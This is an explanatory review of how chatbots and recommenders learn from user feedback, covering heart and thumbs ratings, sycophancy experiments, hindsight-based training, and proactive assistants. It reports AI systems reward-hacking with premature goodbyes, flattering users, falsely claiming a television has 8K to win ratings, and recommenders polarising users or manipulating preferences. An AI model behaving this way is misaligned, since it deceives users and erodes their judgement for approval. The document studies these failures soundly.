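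The replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In one example, a person greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish.

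This is reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation that went well, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. The chatbot then said goodbye in conversations that people had not finished, where a goodbye did not indicate satisfaction.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of replies with a goodbye rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Per million replies, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts and produced about 21,000 more goodbyes.

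Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. Christakopoulou and colleagues' cut-off similarly ignored engagement with items that people probably found unsatisfying. In the invented example, if thumbs counted only for answers that scored at least 0.75 on the main reward, the flattering answer would get no credit for its thumbs score of 0.90. But a flattering answer that scored 0.76 on the main reward would get that credit and win, so the remedy depends on how well the main reward detects flattery. Meta had not tested the idea and instead kept the weight on hearts low.

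### People rate agreement as good advice

Neither company's results show how much users reward a chatbot just for taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

They first found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

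These tests used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). For the experiments, that version also generated the agreeable replies, which sided with posters the community had found at fault. GPT-4o was therefore already too agreeable in some cases before the April update, which made the tendency worse.

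In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

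In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. The agreeable reply increased how right they felt by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read the agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive.

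These results are a problem for any system that learns from ratings, because the replies that people rated higher also made them less willing to repair a relationship. Rewarding return visits may not solve this. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, and OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But if people prefer to return to a chatbot that takes their side, a reward for return visits could also encourage chatbots to side with users. However, Cheng and colleagues asked only what people intended to do, and someone whose friendship ended after bad advice might feel differently about the chatbot a month later.

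The experiments probably overstate how much people like flattery. The disagreeing chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and the experiments had no neutral version for comparison. Some people may have been reacting against the condemnation, and might have rated a tactful, candid adviser as highly as the agreeable one. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so people who felt more in the right weren't necessarily mistaken. The Reddit disputes are better evidence of poor judgement, because the community had judged the person to be in the wrong in each one.

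Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People described testing ChatGPT for flattery by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or asking another chatbot the same question. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. A thumbs-up could therefore come from someone the affirmation had helped or someone it had misled.

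The researchers had searched for words related to sycophancy, so their sample is weak evidence of how many users notice it. In the preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues found that people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. Many people may not think to test an adviser that already seems impartial.

### What users praise and complain about

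People also give chatbots feedback in words, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined this feedback in two public collections of conversations. One came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and the other from people comparing models on Chatbot Arena. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

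Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. The researchers found examples of people praising a model for answering a request it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A model trained to earn this praise would learn to comply with such requests. Meta's reward model had a related bias against justified refusals.

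The researchers then used KTO to train two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, on replies that users had praised or complained about. With feedback from Chatbot Arena, Vicuna's score stayed at 6.09 on an easier test and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder one. Mistral improved from 3.09 to 3.88 on the easier test and barely changed on the harder one. Feedback from the other collection helped Mistral on both tests but again lowered Vicuna's score on the harder one. Both models did better on the harder test when they were trained instead to imitate a stronger model's answers to randomly chosen prompts.

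The labelling also added noise. An AI sorted users' messages into praise, complaints and neither, and in complete conversations it agreed with the human labels only 55% of the time. Some of the training examples therefore probably had the wrong label. Thumbs and hearts avoid this error because the user supplies the label directly.

The AI judges that score such tests may also undervalue what feedback contributes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* looked at cases from real conversations where a model had fixed a problem only after seeing the user's complaint. An AI judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, often choosing the answer that still had the problem. This casts some doubt on the disappointing training results. But the experiment tested revised answers, not trained models, so it can't show how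 much better the real results were.

A justified complaint may not apply to other users. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That is useful for this person's next recipe, but a poor reason to change everyone's. An AI filter in the same study judged that only 48% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions that they checked. The filter could tell the two kinds of complaint apart because users had written what they wanted. A thumbs-down from the user who wanted a vegan recipe would have looked the same as one for a recipe that didn't work.

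### OpenAI's rules since the update

In March 2026, OpenAI published a broader set of tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, including its guidance on honesty and personality (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The company had promised better tests of this kind after the GPT-4o rollback almost 11 months earlier.

OpenAI also revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules because people differ in what they like, and treats a user's comments and context as evidence of that person's preferences. Models should still approach questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer such a request from what the user seems to want to hear.

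thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reproduces an example in which a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the views of both supporters and critics, and the bad one silently adopts a slant against the court's conservative majority. As thezvi points out, the slanted answer is what a model would give if it wanted a thumbs-up at any cost.

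In the new text, OpenAI also criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval". It wants a model to consider how the user might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it. But it should leave the decision to the user, because a model that privately decides what people really want would undermine their control.

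CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully meet these goals. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, not the rewards OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI kept collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after the rollback, including on the cards in ChatGPT Pulse, and did not say in either of its 2025 explanations how much weight these ratings would have in future.

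## 2022 to 2026: asking for the judgement later

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to do this is to reward a system for what users still endorse once they know how things turned out. YouTube's surveys ask viewers to look back on a video, but a viewer may need weeks to discover whether a recipe or an investment tip was any good. A system that waits for such judgements has to keep choosing what to show in the meantime, and Spotify found a way to learn during the wait.

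### Two months to judge a podcast

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) aimed to recommend podcasts that Spotify users would keep listening to. The reward was the number of days on which someone returned to a show in the 59 days after first playing it. The middle half of the shows in the data averaged between 2.6 and 4.6 days, so a good choice could bring a listener back almost twice as often as a poor one. But the full count for a new show takes two months to collect. Next-day returns are available much sooner, but they can miss a show that people play every weekend.

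Their method uses the evidence from each day as it arrives:

1. The system studies older shows to learn how many days people usually listen, how well early listening predicts later listening, and how much the listeners of one show differ from each other.
2. A new show starts with the average of the older shows as its estimate, and a wide range of uncertainty.
3. Every day, the system checks which of the show's listeners came back, then updates the estimate and narrows the range.
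4. To pick a show, it draws a random value from each show's range and recommends the show with the highest draw. This is *Thompson sampling*. It explores because a show with a wide range sometimes draws a high value.

A simplified version of the third step uses only the first week:

estimate = usual total + k × (this show's first-week average − usual first-week average)

k = c ÷ (v + n ÷ number of listeners)

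Here c measures how strongly first-week listening and the total vary together across older shows, v measures how much first-week listening varies between shows, and n measures how much it varies between listeners of the same show.

In an invented example, c is 0.2, v is 0.04 and n is 2. Older shows averaged 1.2 days in the first week and 4 days in total, and a new show averages 1.5 days in its first week. If 50 people have tried it, k is 2.5 and the estimate is 4.75 days. If 1,000 people have tried it, k is about 4.8 and the estimate is 5.4 days. More listeners make the first-week average more reliable, but some uncertainty remains because two shows with the same first week can still diverge in the second month.

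At Spotify, early listening was a good guide. McDonald and colleagues calculated that, with enough listeners, the first eight days of listening would explain half of the variation between shows, and the first month would explain 95%.

They then simulated six months of recommendations from 200 new shows, using real listening records. A version that waited for the full count chose badly for the first 60 days. A version that relied on next-day returns did well for about a month, then settled on a few mediocre shows and stopped improving. The new method did better than both and nearly as well as a hypothetical system that learned each listener's full count immediately.

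### The live test

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, reported an A/B test on a shelf of podcasts that the user had never played. Spotify ranked the shelf by

score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening if they do

A show with a 10% chance and three expected listening days scores 0.30, and one with a 6% chance and six expected listening days scores 0.36, so the second ranks higher. In the control group, the system estimated listening days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and it gave every newer show the same default value. In the other group, it updated its estimates as listeners came back or stayed away.

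| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying the show | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

These are very large gains for a mature product, and Spotify has since introduced the method for all users. The two groups saw about the same number of recommendations for new shows, so the improvement came from choosing better shows and better audiences for them. The live system always showed the highest-scoring shows and did not explore on purpose, so the result is evidence that the predictions helped but does not test Thompson sampling.

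The predictions depend on new shows behaving like old ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed what the system had learned from older shows, it did no better in simulation than waiting two months. A new format with an unusual pattern of listening could mislead it.

The reward also still consists of behaviour. Twenty days of listening show a habit, but nobody asked the listeners whether the habit was worth having. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also relies on behaviour. It predicts retention from earlier signals, such as whether an item leads someone to explore a series of related ones. In a long-running A/B test, the method increased both engagement and retention. It could be more useful if it predicted people's later judgements instead. A service could collect a few thoughtful ratings after two months and learn which early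 signals predict them.

### Rating a forecast

For some information, the delay slows learning and also lets the system influence its own rating. A shopper who rates a chatbot's buying advice before the television arrives is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and that expectation is based mostly on what the chatbot told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this lets the chatbot raise its rating without improving its advice.

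Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. An honest chatbot says that no television in the shop has 8K, so the shopper buys nothing and expects to gain 0. A dishonest one convinces the shopper that a television is 95% likely to have 8K, so the shopper buys it and expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The dishonest advice therefore looks better by 0.90 before delivery but turns out to be worse by 1 afterwards.

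Lang and colleagues studied raters who couldn't see everything the assistant had done. Here the rater can read the whole conversation and still be wrong, because the consequences haven't happened yet.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer them for the sake of training would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

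1. A chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. The customer compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better service.
4. The chatbot trains on these choices with the usual methods.

The simulator must not rely on the chatbot's sales talk, or the chatbot could distort the simulated outcome as well as the customer's forecast. Keeping the simulator separate from the sales talk removes the incentive to distort the outcome this way, even if the simulator makes mistakes. But a chatbot could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator wrongly rates as good.

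Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings become more accurate as the rater sees further into the future. The improvement is slower when later effects matter more, so a month of hindsight would be plenty for rating a television but far too short for a pension. If the value of an effect falls by 1% for each day of delay, a month of hindsight reduces the largest possible error by about a quarter, and a year reduces it by 97%.

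### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each chatbot had information on the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, simulated the customers and the outcomes.

Actual benefit was −1 if the customer's choice lacked a required feature and 0 if they chose nothing. If the choice was suitable, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438. Buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the other 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television at $1,010 and falsely described it as 8K, though its listing did not give the resolution.

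For a small Llama 2 chatbot trained with a reward model, the average results were as follows. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction until it was almost perfect, but it lowered the benefit to customers. They ended up with a score below 0, which is what they would have scored by buying nothing, so the advice was worse than none. Hindsight made the benefit positive, even when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes less accurately. But a benefit of 0.18 is still far below the 1 that a customer would get from the cheapest suitable product.

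The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, who each had to shop for a product with a required feature. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
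|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for products that rely on a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05 points, well within the margin of error, although one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. A company A/B testing them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

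This is stronger evidence than the simulation, because real people gave the ratings. But the participants weren't spending their own money, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and each purchase had one result that was easy to check. Most advice about careers or relationships has no such result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

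A chatbot trained on hindsight could still leave out useful information. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 one met the requirement. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted as promised, and saw no sign of having overpaid by $180. The simulated customers usually learned only about the product they had bought. A fuller version of the method told them everything about all the options, which brought their satisfaction and benefit closer together, but real shoppers rarely get that information.

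### Forethought's recommender

Forethought applied the idea to feeds in January 2026, in a rough design for a recommender that people would be happy to have used weeks later. A few days after reading or watching something, users would rate whether it had been worthwhile. The system would combine these ratings with other evidence:

- what the user is naturally drawn to
- whether an item led to others the user found worthwhile, or to ones that felt empty
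- when the user was glad to have stopped and done something else, such as chores or a nap
- occasional longer interviews about what the user wants

Users could also ask for something specific, such as an item that is light but not mindless.

Each signal is meant to correct the others. If someone opens every celebrity story but says a few days later that none was worth reading, the ratings should reduce the influence of the clicks. If the same person rates long economics articles highly but never finishes one, the behaviour suggests that the ratings reflect who they would like to be. An interview could help settle which signal to trust. Forethought doesn't say how much weight each signal should get. The GPT-4o update showed that a poor choice of weights can undo the benefit of having several signals.

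Forethought has two main doubts about the data. People may not know what they want from a feed, or may misjudge afterwards which items were useful. There may also be too few ratings, because a good system needs a lot of data about people's long-term preferences, and people may not provide it until the system is good.

Because detailed judgements are scarce, the proposal is to collect them occasionally and learn to predict them from more plentiful data, much as Spotify predicts two months of listening from the first days. Forethought also suggests starting with people who want the product enough to put up with clumsy questions. Their answers would be useful, but these people may be unhappy with their social media habits and want different things from everyone else. Nobody has yet tested the complete design.

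### Fewer ratings, and harder to credit

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate their chatbot conversations and then rate them again later. Of 182 conversations, 71 (39%) got both ratings. If 2% of a service's users answered a first question, as in Google's surveys, and 39% of them answered a second, someone who got a card every morning would supply about three pairs of ratings a year. The real number would probably be lower, because the people in the study had agreed to take part.

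The late ratings added information because some people changed their minds after trying the advice, and others after checking it with another chatbot, a website or a person. The changes were concentrated in certain conversations, and the clearest shift was in how much people trusted the answer. A service could therefore ask follow-up questions only when people are likely to act on its advice or check it, such as advice about a repair or a purchase.

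*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a much more plentiful kind of hindsight, the user's next message. If a chatbot writes a paragraph and the user replies that they had asked for only yes or no, the same model reads this complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the paragraph. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the mistake, so training discourages them. The model can therefore learn from people who never press a feedback button. But the next message usually arrives before the user has acted on the advice, so a shopper who believes a false claim about a television will probably just say thank you.

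The longer a service waits, the harder it is to tell which item deserves the credit. At Spotify, a recommendation that leads directly to a first play gets credit for all of that person's listening to the show over the next 60 days. If the person ignores the recommendation and later finds the show by searching, the recommendation gets no credit. This rule is easy to apply, but it credits recommendations for listening that would have happened anyway and misses any that prompted the later search.

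Assigning credit is even harder for a feed, because someone who feels better informed after a month may have seen thousands of items, and no simple rule can divide the credit among them. Forethought proposes asking about individual items, which avoids this problem only as long as people remember the items.

### When hindsight misleads

People who judge fairly and remember well can also give misleading ratings, because each of them sees only one outcome. If an assistant reminds 1,000 people to back up their photos and 20 of them lose their phones in the following year, those 20 may call the reminder invaluable while the other 980 say it made no difference. The reminder may have been the most useful card of the year, but its approval would be only 2%, because a yes-or-no rating doesn't record how much each person benefited.

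Simulation could help here because a rater could see many possible futures instead of only the one that happened. The shopping experiments didn't test this, since a television either had the required feature or lacked it.

People who follow advice to do nothing usually learn even less. In Liang and colleagues' study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating, so they would not have marked down a chatbot for wrongly telling them that no product was suitable. The same problem arises when an assistant withholds a useful card.

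### Changing the person who gives the rating

A reward that covers a long period also has the weakness that the system can increase it by changing what the user wants. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different choices had recommendations not affected people's preferences.

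In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side. This effect is a simplified version of one that researchers have found on social media.

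The recommender used Q-learning, the method behind Facebook's notifications. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their views. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they had become keener on. It learned the reverse for right-wing users, and gave centrists what they liked because it could not polarise them.

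An invented example shows why a long horizon matters. Suppose seeing eight right-wing articles raises a left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing ones from 40% to 60%. Over 30 articles, showing only left-wing ones gets 12 clicks. Showing the eight right-wing ones first gets 0.8 clicks from those eight and 13.2 from the remaining 22, for a total of 14. Over 12 articles, showing the right-wing ones first would get 3.2 clicks instead of 4.8. This order gets more clicks only if the session has more than 20 articles.

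The reward here was clicks, but asking users for ratings later would not necessarily help, because a polarised user might sincerely rate the feed as excellent after a month.

In the same simulation, a simple rule chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the most successful one. It earned about as much reward as the tampering policy, so a designer might lose little by avoiding tampering. But Q-learning learned the tampering policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

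Spotify's method is less exposed to this strategy because it estimates the value of one recommendation at a time and doesn't plan a sequence for each user. It could still favour a show that changes its listeners, if the change makes them listen more often.

### Penalising a change of taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed estimating, before a recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new policy.

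The designer also needs to decide which changes in taste are acceptable. The researchers suggested two points of comparison that seemed fairly safe: the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would develop if recommendations were random. The new reward added up how much the user would value the chosen items according to their current tastes and each of these two alternatives.

In a simulation with known tastes, the total values were:

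| Value according to | Short-term policy | Long-term policy | Long-term policy with new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term policy scored best when judged by users' current tastes because it had moved their tastes towards ones that made their choices more predictable, which allowed higher engagement in this simulation. Judged by the other two standards, it did more harm than good. The short-term policy also shifted users' tastes, though less, so shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy.

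The new reward largely prevented the unwanted shift, even when the researchers trained the policy on predicted tastes instead of true ones. Engagement fell by 30%, a loss the researchers describe as slight but few companies would willingly accept. The penalty could also discourage good changes. For example, someone who learns to enjoy opera has moved away from their original tastes, and a random feed might never have led them to it.

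### Evidence from real feeds

In both simulations, the researchers designed users whose preferences a recommender could change to increase its reward. The simulations show that a learner will do so when it can, but not how often that opportunity exists on real platforms.

Evidence from real platforms is hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign for one category of content had lasting effects on users' feeds. The paper attributes this to the recommender updating its estimates of users' interests based on their responses during the campaign. If it had previously underestimated their interest in the category, their feeds could change permanently even though their tastes had stayed the same. An increase in consumption after a platform promotes something therefore doesn't show that the platform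 changed what people want.

Users may also limit a recommender's influence by consuming less of what it recommends. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who do this as their opinions drift. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting their opinions, and they prefer this strategy to leaving their consumption unchanged. This is a reasonable objection to treating users as passive, but it is a mathematical result that assumes people respond to the drift, and someone whose views change slowly may not notice it.

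### Which version of the user should decide?

Even perfect measurement would not settle whose judgement counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and finds that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. In hindsight she would approve of the assistant, although the outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

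RLHS avoids this problem by assuming that people's preferences stay the same and only their information improves. That assumption is sensible when someone is looking for an 8K television, but less so when they consult an assistant every day for years.

Relying on the user's original preferences has the opposite fault. In another example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first never wants to see conspiracy theories, but would always want to see them if he became a believer. A system that follows the preferences he had when he started using it protects him if he started before his conversion. If he started afterwards, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and never helps him reconsider. It's impossible to tell from the numbers in the example which Bob is right, and the same numbers could describe someone persuaded to give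 up a prejudice.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences a system should serve, and finds faults in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that in many situations they allow the system only to do nothing. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because when friends' wishes change, people manage to help them without first settling which wishes should count.

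## 2024 to 2026: assistants that choose when to speak

A *proactive assistant* is an AI system that can start an interaction before the user asks. It might check the time, the screen or a camera every few minutes but find something worth mentioning only a handful of times a day, so its best action is usually to do nothing. Horvitz's 1999 threshold gives a rule for when to speak, but someone must first supply the probabilities and specify how bad each kind of mistake would be. Since 2024, researchers have used feedback to train language models to make this decision, and the models also learn to write the message.

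In an early study, *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu and colleagues trained language models to decide when to offer help. They first collected 6,790 training events from coding, writing and daily life, and trained a reward model on people's judgements about whether to accept or reject an offer. Kim, Choi and colleagues pointed out in *ProPerSim* (2025) that research rarely accounted for how people differ in when they want to hear from an assistant and what they find useful.

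### Users rate only what they receive

A proactive assistant can send a useful alert, send a needless one, miss a need or correctly stay silent. Users normally see a question such as "was this helpful?" only after an alert, so missed needs and correct silences get no rating.

In an invented example, a day has 100 moments at which an assistant could speak, and the user needs something at 10 of them. The user says yes to every useful alert and to no others. The numbers in brackets are the points a designer might give if someone could judge every moment, including those when the assistant stays silent.

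| | Talkative | Cautious | Selective | Always silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful alerts (+1) | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Needless alerts (−1) | 90 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed needs (−1) | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct silences (+1) | 0 | 90 | 86 | 90 |
| Number of yes answers | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that get a yes | 10% | 100% | 67% | – |
| Points over all moments | −80 | 84 | 88 | 80 |
| F1 score | 18% | 33% | 73% | 0% |

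The talkative assistant scores higher if the reward is the number of yes answers, because its 90 needless alerts don't lower that number. Rewarding the share of alerts that get a yes favours the cautious assistant instead, since the needs it misses don't affect the share. Users may also say yes to compliments, so the cautious assistant could send two compliments, miss all 10 needs and keep its perfect rating.

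Scoring every moment favours the selective assistant, but only narrowly. The silent one gets 80 points without helping anybody, and the rarer the needs are, the harder it is to beat. Researchers therefore often use the *F1 score*, which ignores correct silences. It combines *precision*, the share of alerts that were useful, with *recall*, the share of needs that the assistant met:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

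Both measures require someone to say whether the user needed anything when the assistant said nothing. A simulated user can answer that question all day, which few real users would do.

### Preference pairs from a simulated home

Kim and colleagues created 32 simulated people, each with a personality, an occupation, daily habits and written preferences about suggestions. A language model acted out each person's days at home while the assistant repeated four steps:

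1. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant looks at what the user is doing and writes two candidate actions. One of them can be "No Recommendation".
2. Another language model plays the user and scores each candidate from 0 to 4. It gives one point each for content that suits the user, an acceptable frequency, good timing, and a suitable and safe manner.
3. The system stores the two candidates as a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred action.
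4. At the end of the day, the assistant picks 200 stored pairs at random and trains on them with direct preference optimisation.

The simulated user scores silence by the same four standards as a suggestion. The assistant gets the point for frequency only if it speaks neither too often nor too rarely, so staying silent when the user needs help can lower its score.

The simulated user also rates both candidates, whereas a real person would see at most one. This removes the usual bandit restriction of getting feedback only on the chosen option. It also produces a lot of feedback, with 360 decisions and 720 ratings in a 15-hour day.

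Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3, and suggestions fell from 24 an hour to about 6. The assistant made one decision every 2.5 minutes, so at 24 an hour it was speaking at every opportunity. Six an hour was still far more than many of the simulated people wanted. One had asked for two suggestions every three hours, and another for two a day.

The assistant could still score well because a suggestion that comes too often loses only one of its four points. In one example, a book recommendation exceeds the user's preferred frequency and still scores 3. Kim and colleagues count any suggestion with at least 3 points as successful, so their success rate, which rose from 51% to 72%, can include suggestions that come too often. Silence also scored lower for suiting the user's preferences, at about 0.61 compared with 0.83 for suggestions after training, which may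 have given the assistant a reason to keep talking.

The scoring has no separate item for how much suggestions disrupt concentration. Kim and colleagues had surveyed 353 people about ten possible standards, and fewer than half thought this one was necessary. The timing point partly covers disruption, but a survey is a poor way to measure it, since people aren't being interrupted at work while they fill one in.

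### Common preferences first, personal ones later

Real users won't give hundreds of ratings a day, so Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used simulated people to teach an assistant common preferences. Each real user would then only have to correct the assistant.

In the first stage, GPT-4.1 simulated 1,000 people with backgrounds based on US census statistics and generated a week of activities for each. At moments when help might be useful, an assistant proposed an action. The simulated person judged whether it was appropriate, explained why and described a better response. This produced about 100,000 examples. A small language model then learned to write the preferred responses and to recognise which preferences mattered in each situation, such as timing, tone or how much control the user wanted to keep. This stage used no numerical reward because the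 model learned by imitation.

The second stage is small enough to run on the user's phone. It uses *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal calculations as it writes and leaves its weights unchanged:

1. After each proactive message, the user accepts, rejects or ignores it. The user can also rate five aspects of it from 1 to 5 and write a comment.
2. The system treats a rejection, an ignored message or any rating below 3 as a complaint.
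3. It runs the unwanted message and the user's comment through the model and records the internal activity that each produces, as a long list of numbers. The average for the comments minus the average for the unwanted messages gives a direction of change.
4. When the model writes later messages, the system adds a multiple of that direction to its internal activity. Repeated complaints increase the multiple up to a limit, and it shrinks again when they stop.

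The assistant learns from complaints instead of a reward, and it gets no feedback when it stays silent. It can therefore learn to hold back if it speaks too often, but it gets no complaint to learn from when it misses a need. Treating ignored messages as complaints adds to this bias towards silence, because someone may act on a useful reminder without tapping anything. However, the assistant did not become clearly more cautious or more aggressive over 500 interactions with each simulated user.

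Xuan and colleagues measured timing and quality separately. Timing is the share of moments at which the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes. Quality is the simulated user's rating of the messages the assistant sent. Before training, the model's timing was right at only 15% of moments, but its messages scored 0.80 out of 1 for quality. A company that collected ratings only on messages would have had little idea how bad the timing was.

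The first stage raised timing to 74% and quality to 0.92. Steering raised timing to 81%, though the paper also reports 88%. On unfamiliar activities, steering's advantage over the first stage alone was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simulated population, and the benefit of personal correction is less certain.

### Learning the right moments by counting

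Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants*, separated the decision to speak from the writing. Their method, EOPA, decides by keeping simple counts for each user, and calls a language model only when it has something to say:

1. Every 2.5 minutes, it reads the time and a short description of what the user is doing.
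2. It looks up how often speaking was right at this time of day and this stage of an activity. It does the same for similar activities.
3. It turns each set of counts into an estimated chance that speaking is right, and divides the estimate by its uncertainty.
4. It adds the two results, with an adjustable weight on the second, and speaks if the total passes a threshold.
5. Feedback shows whether speaking or silence was right, and EOPA updates the counts. From time to time, it also adjusts the weight and the threshold to get the best F1 score on recent moments.

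The estimate in the third step is

(times speaking was right + 2.5 × user's overall rate) ÷ (earlier moments + 2.5)

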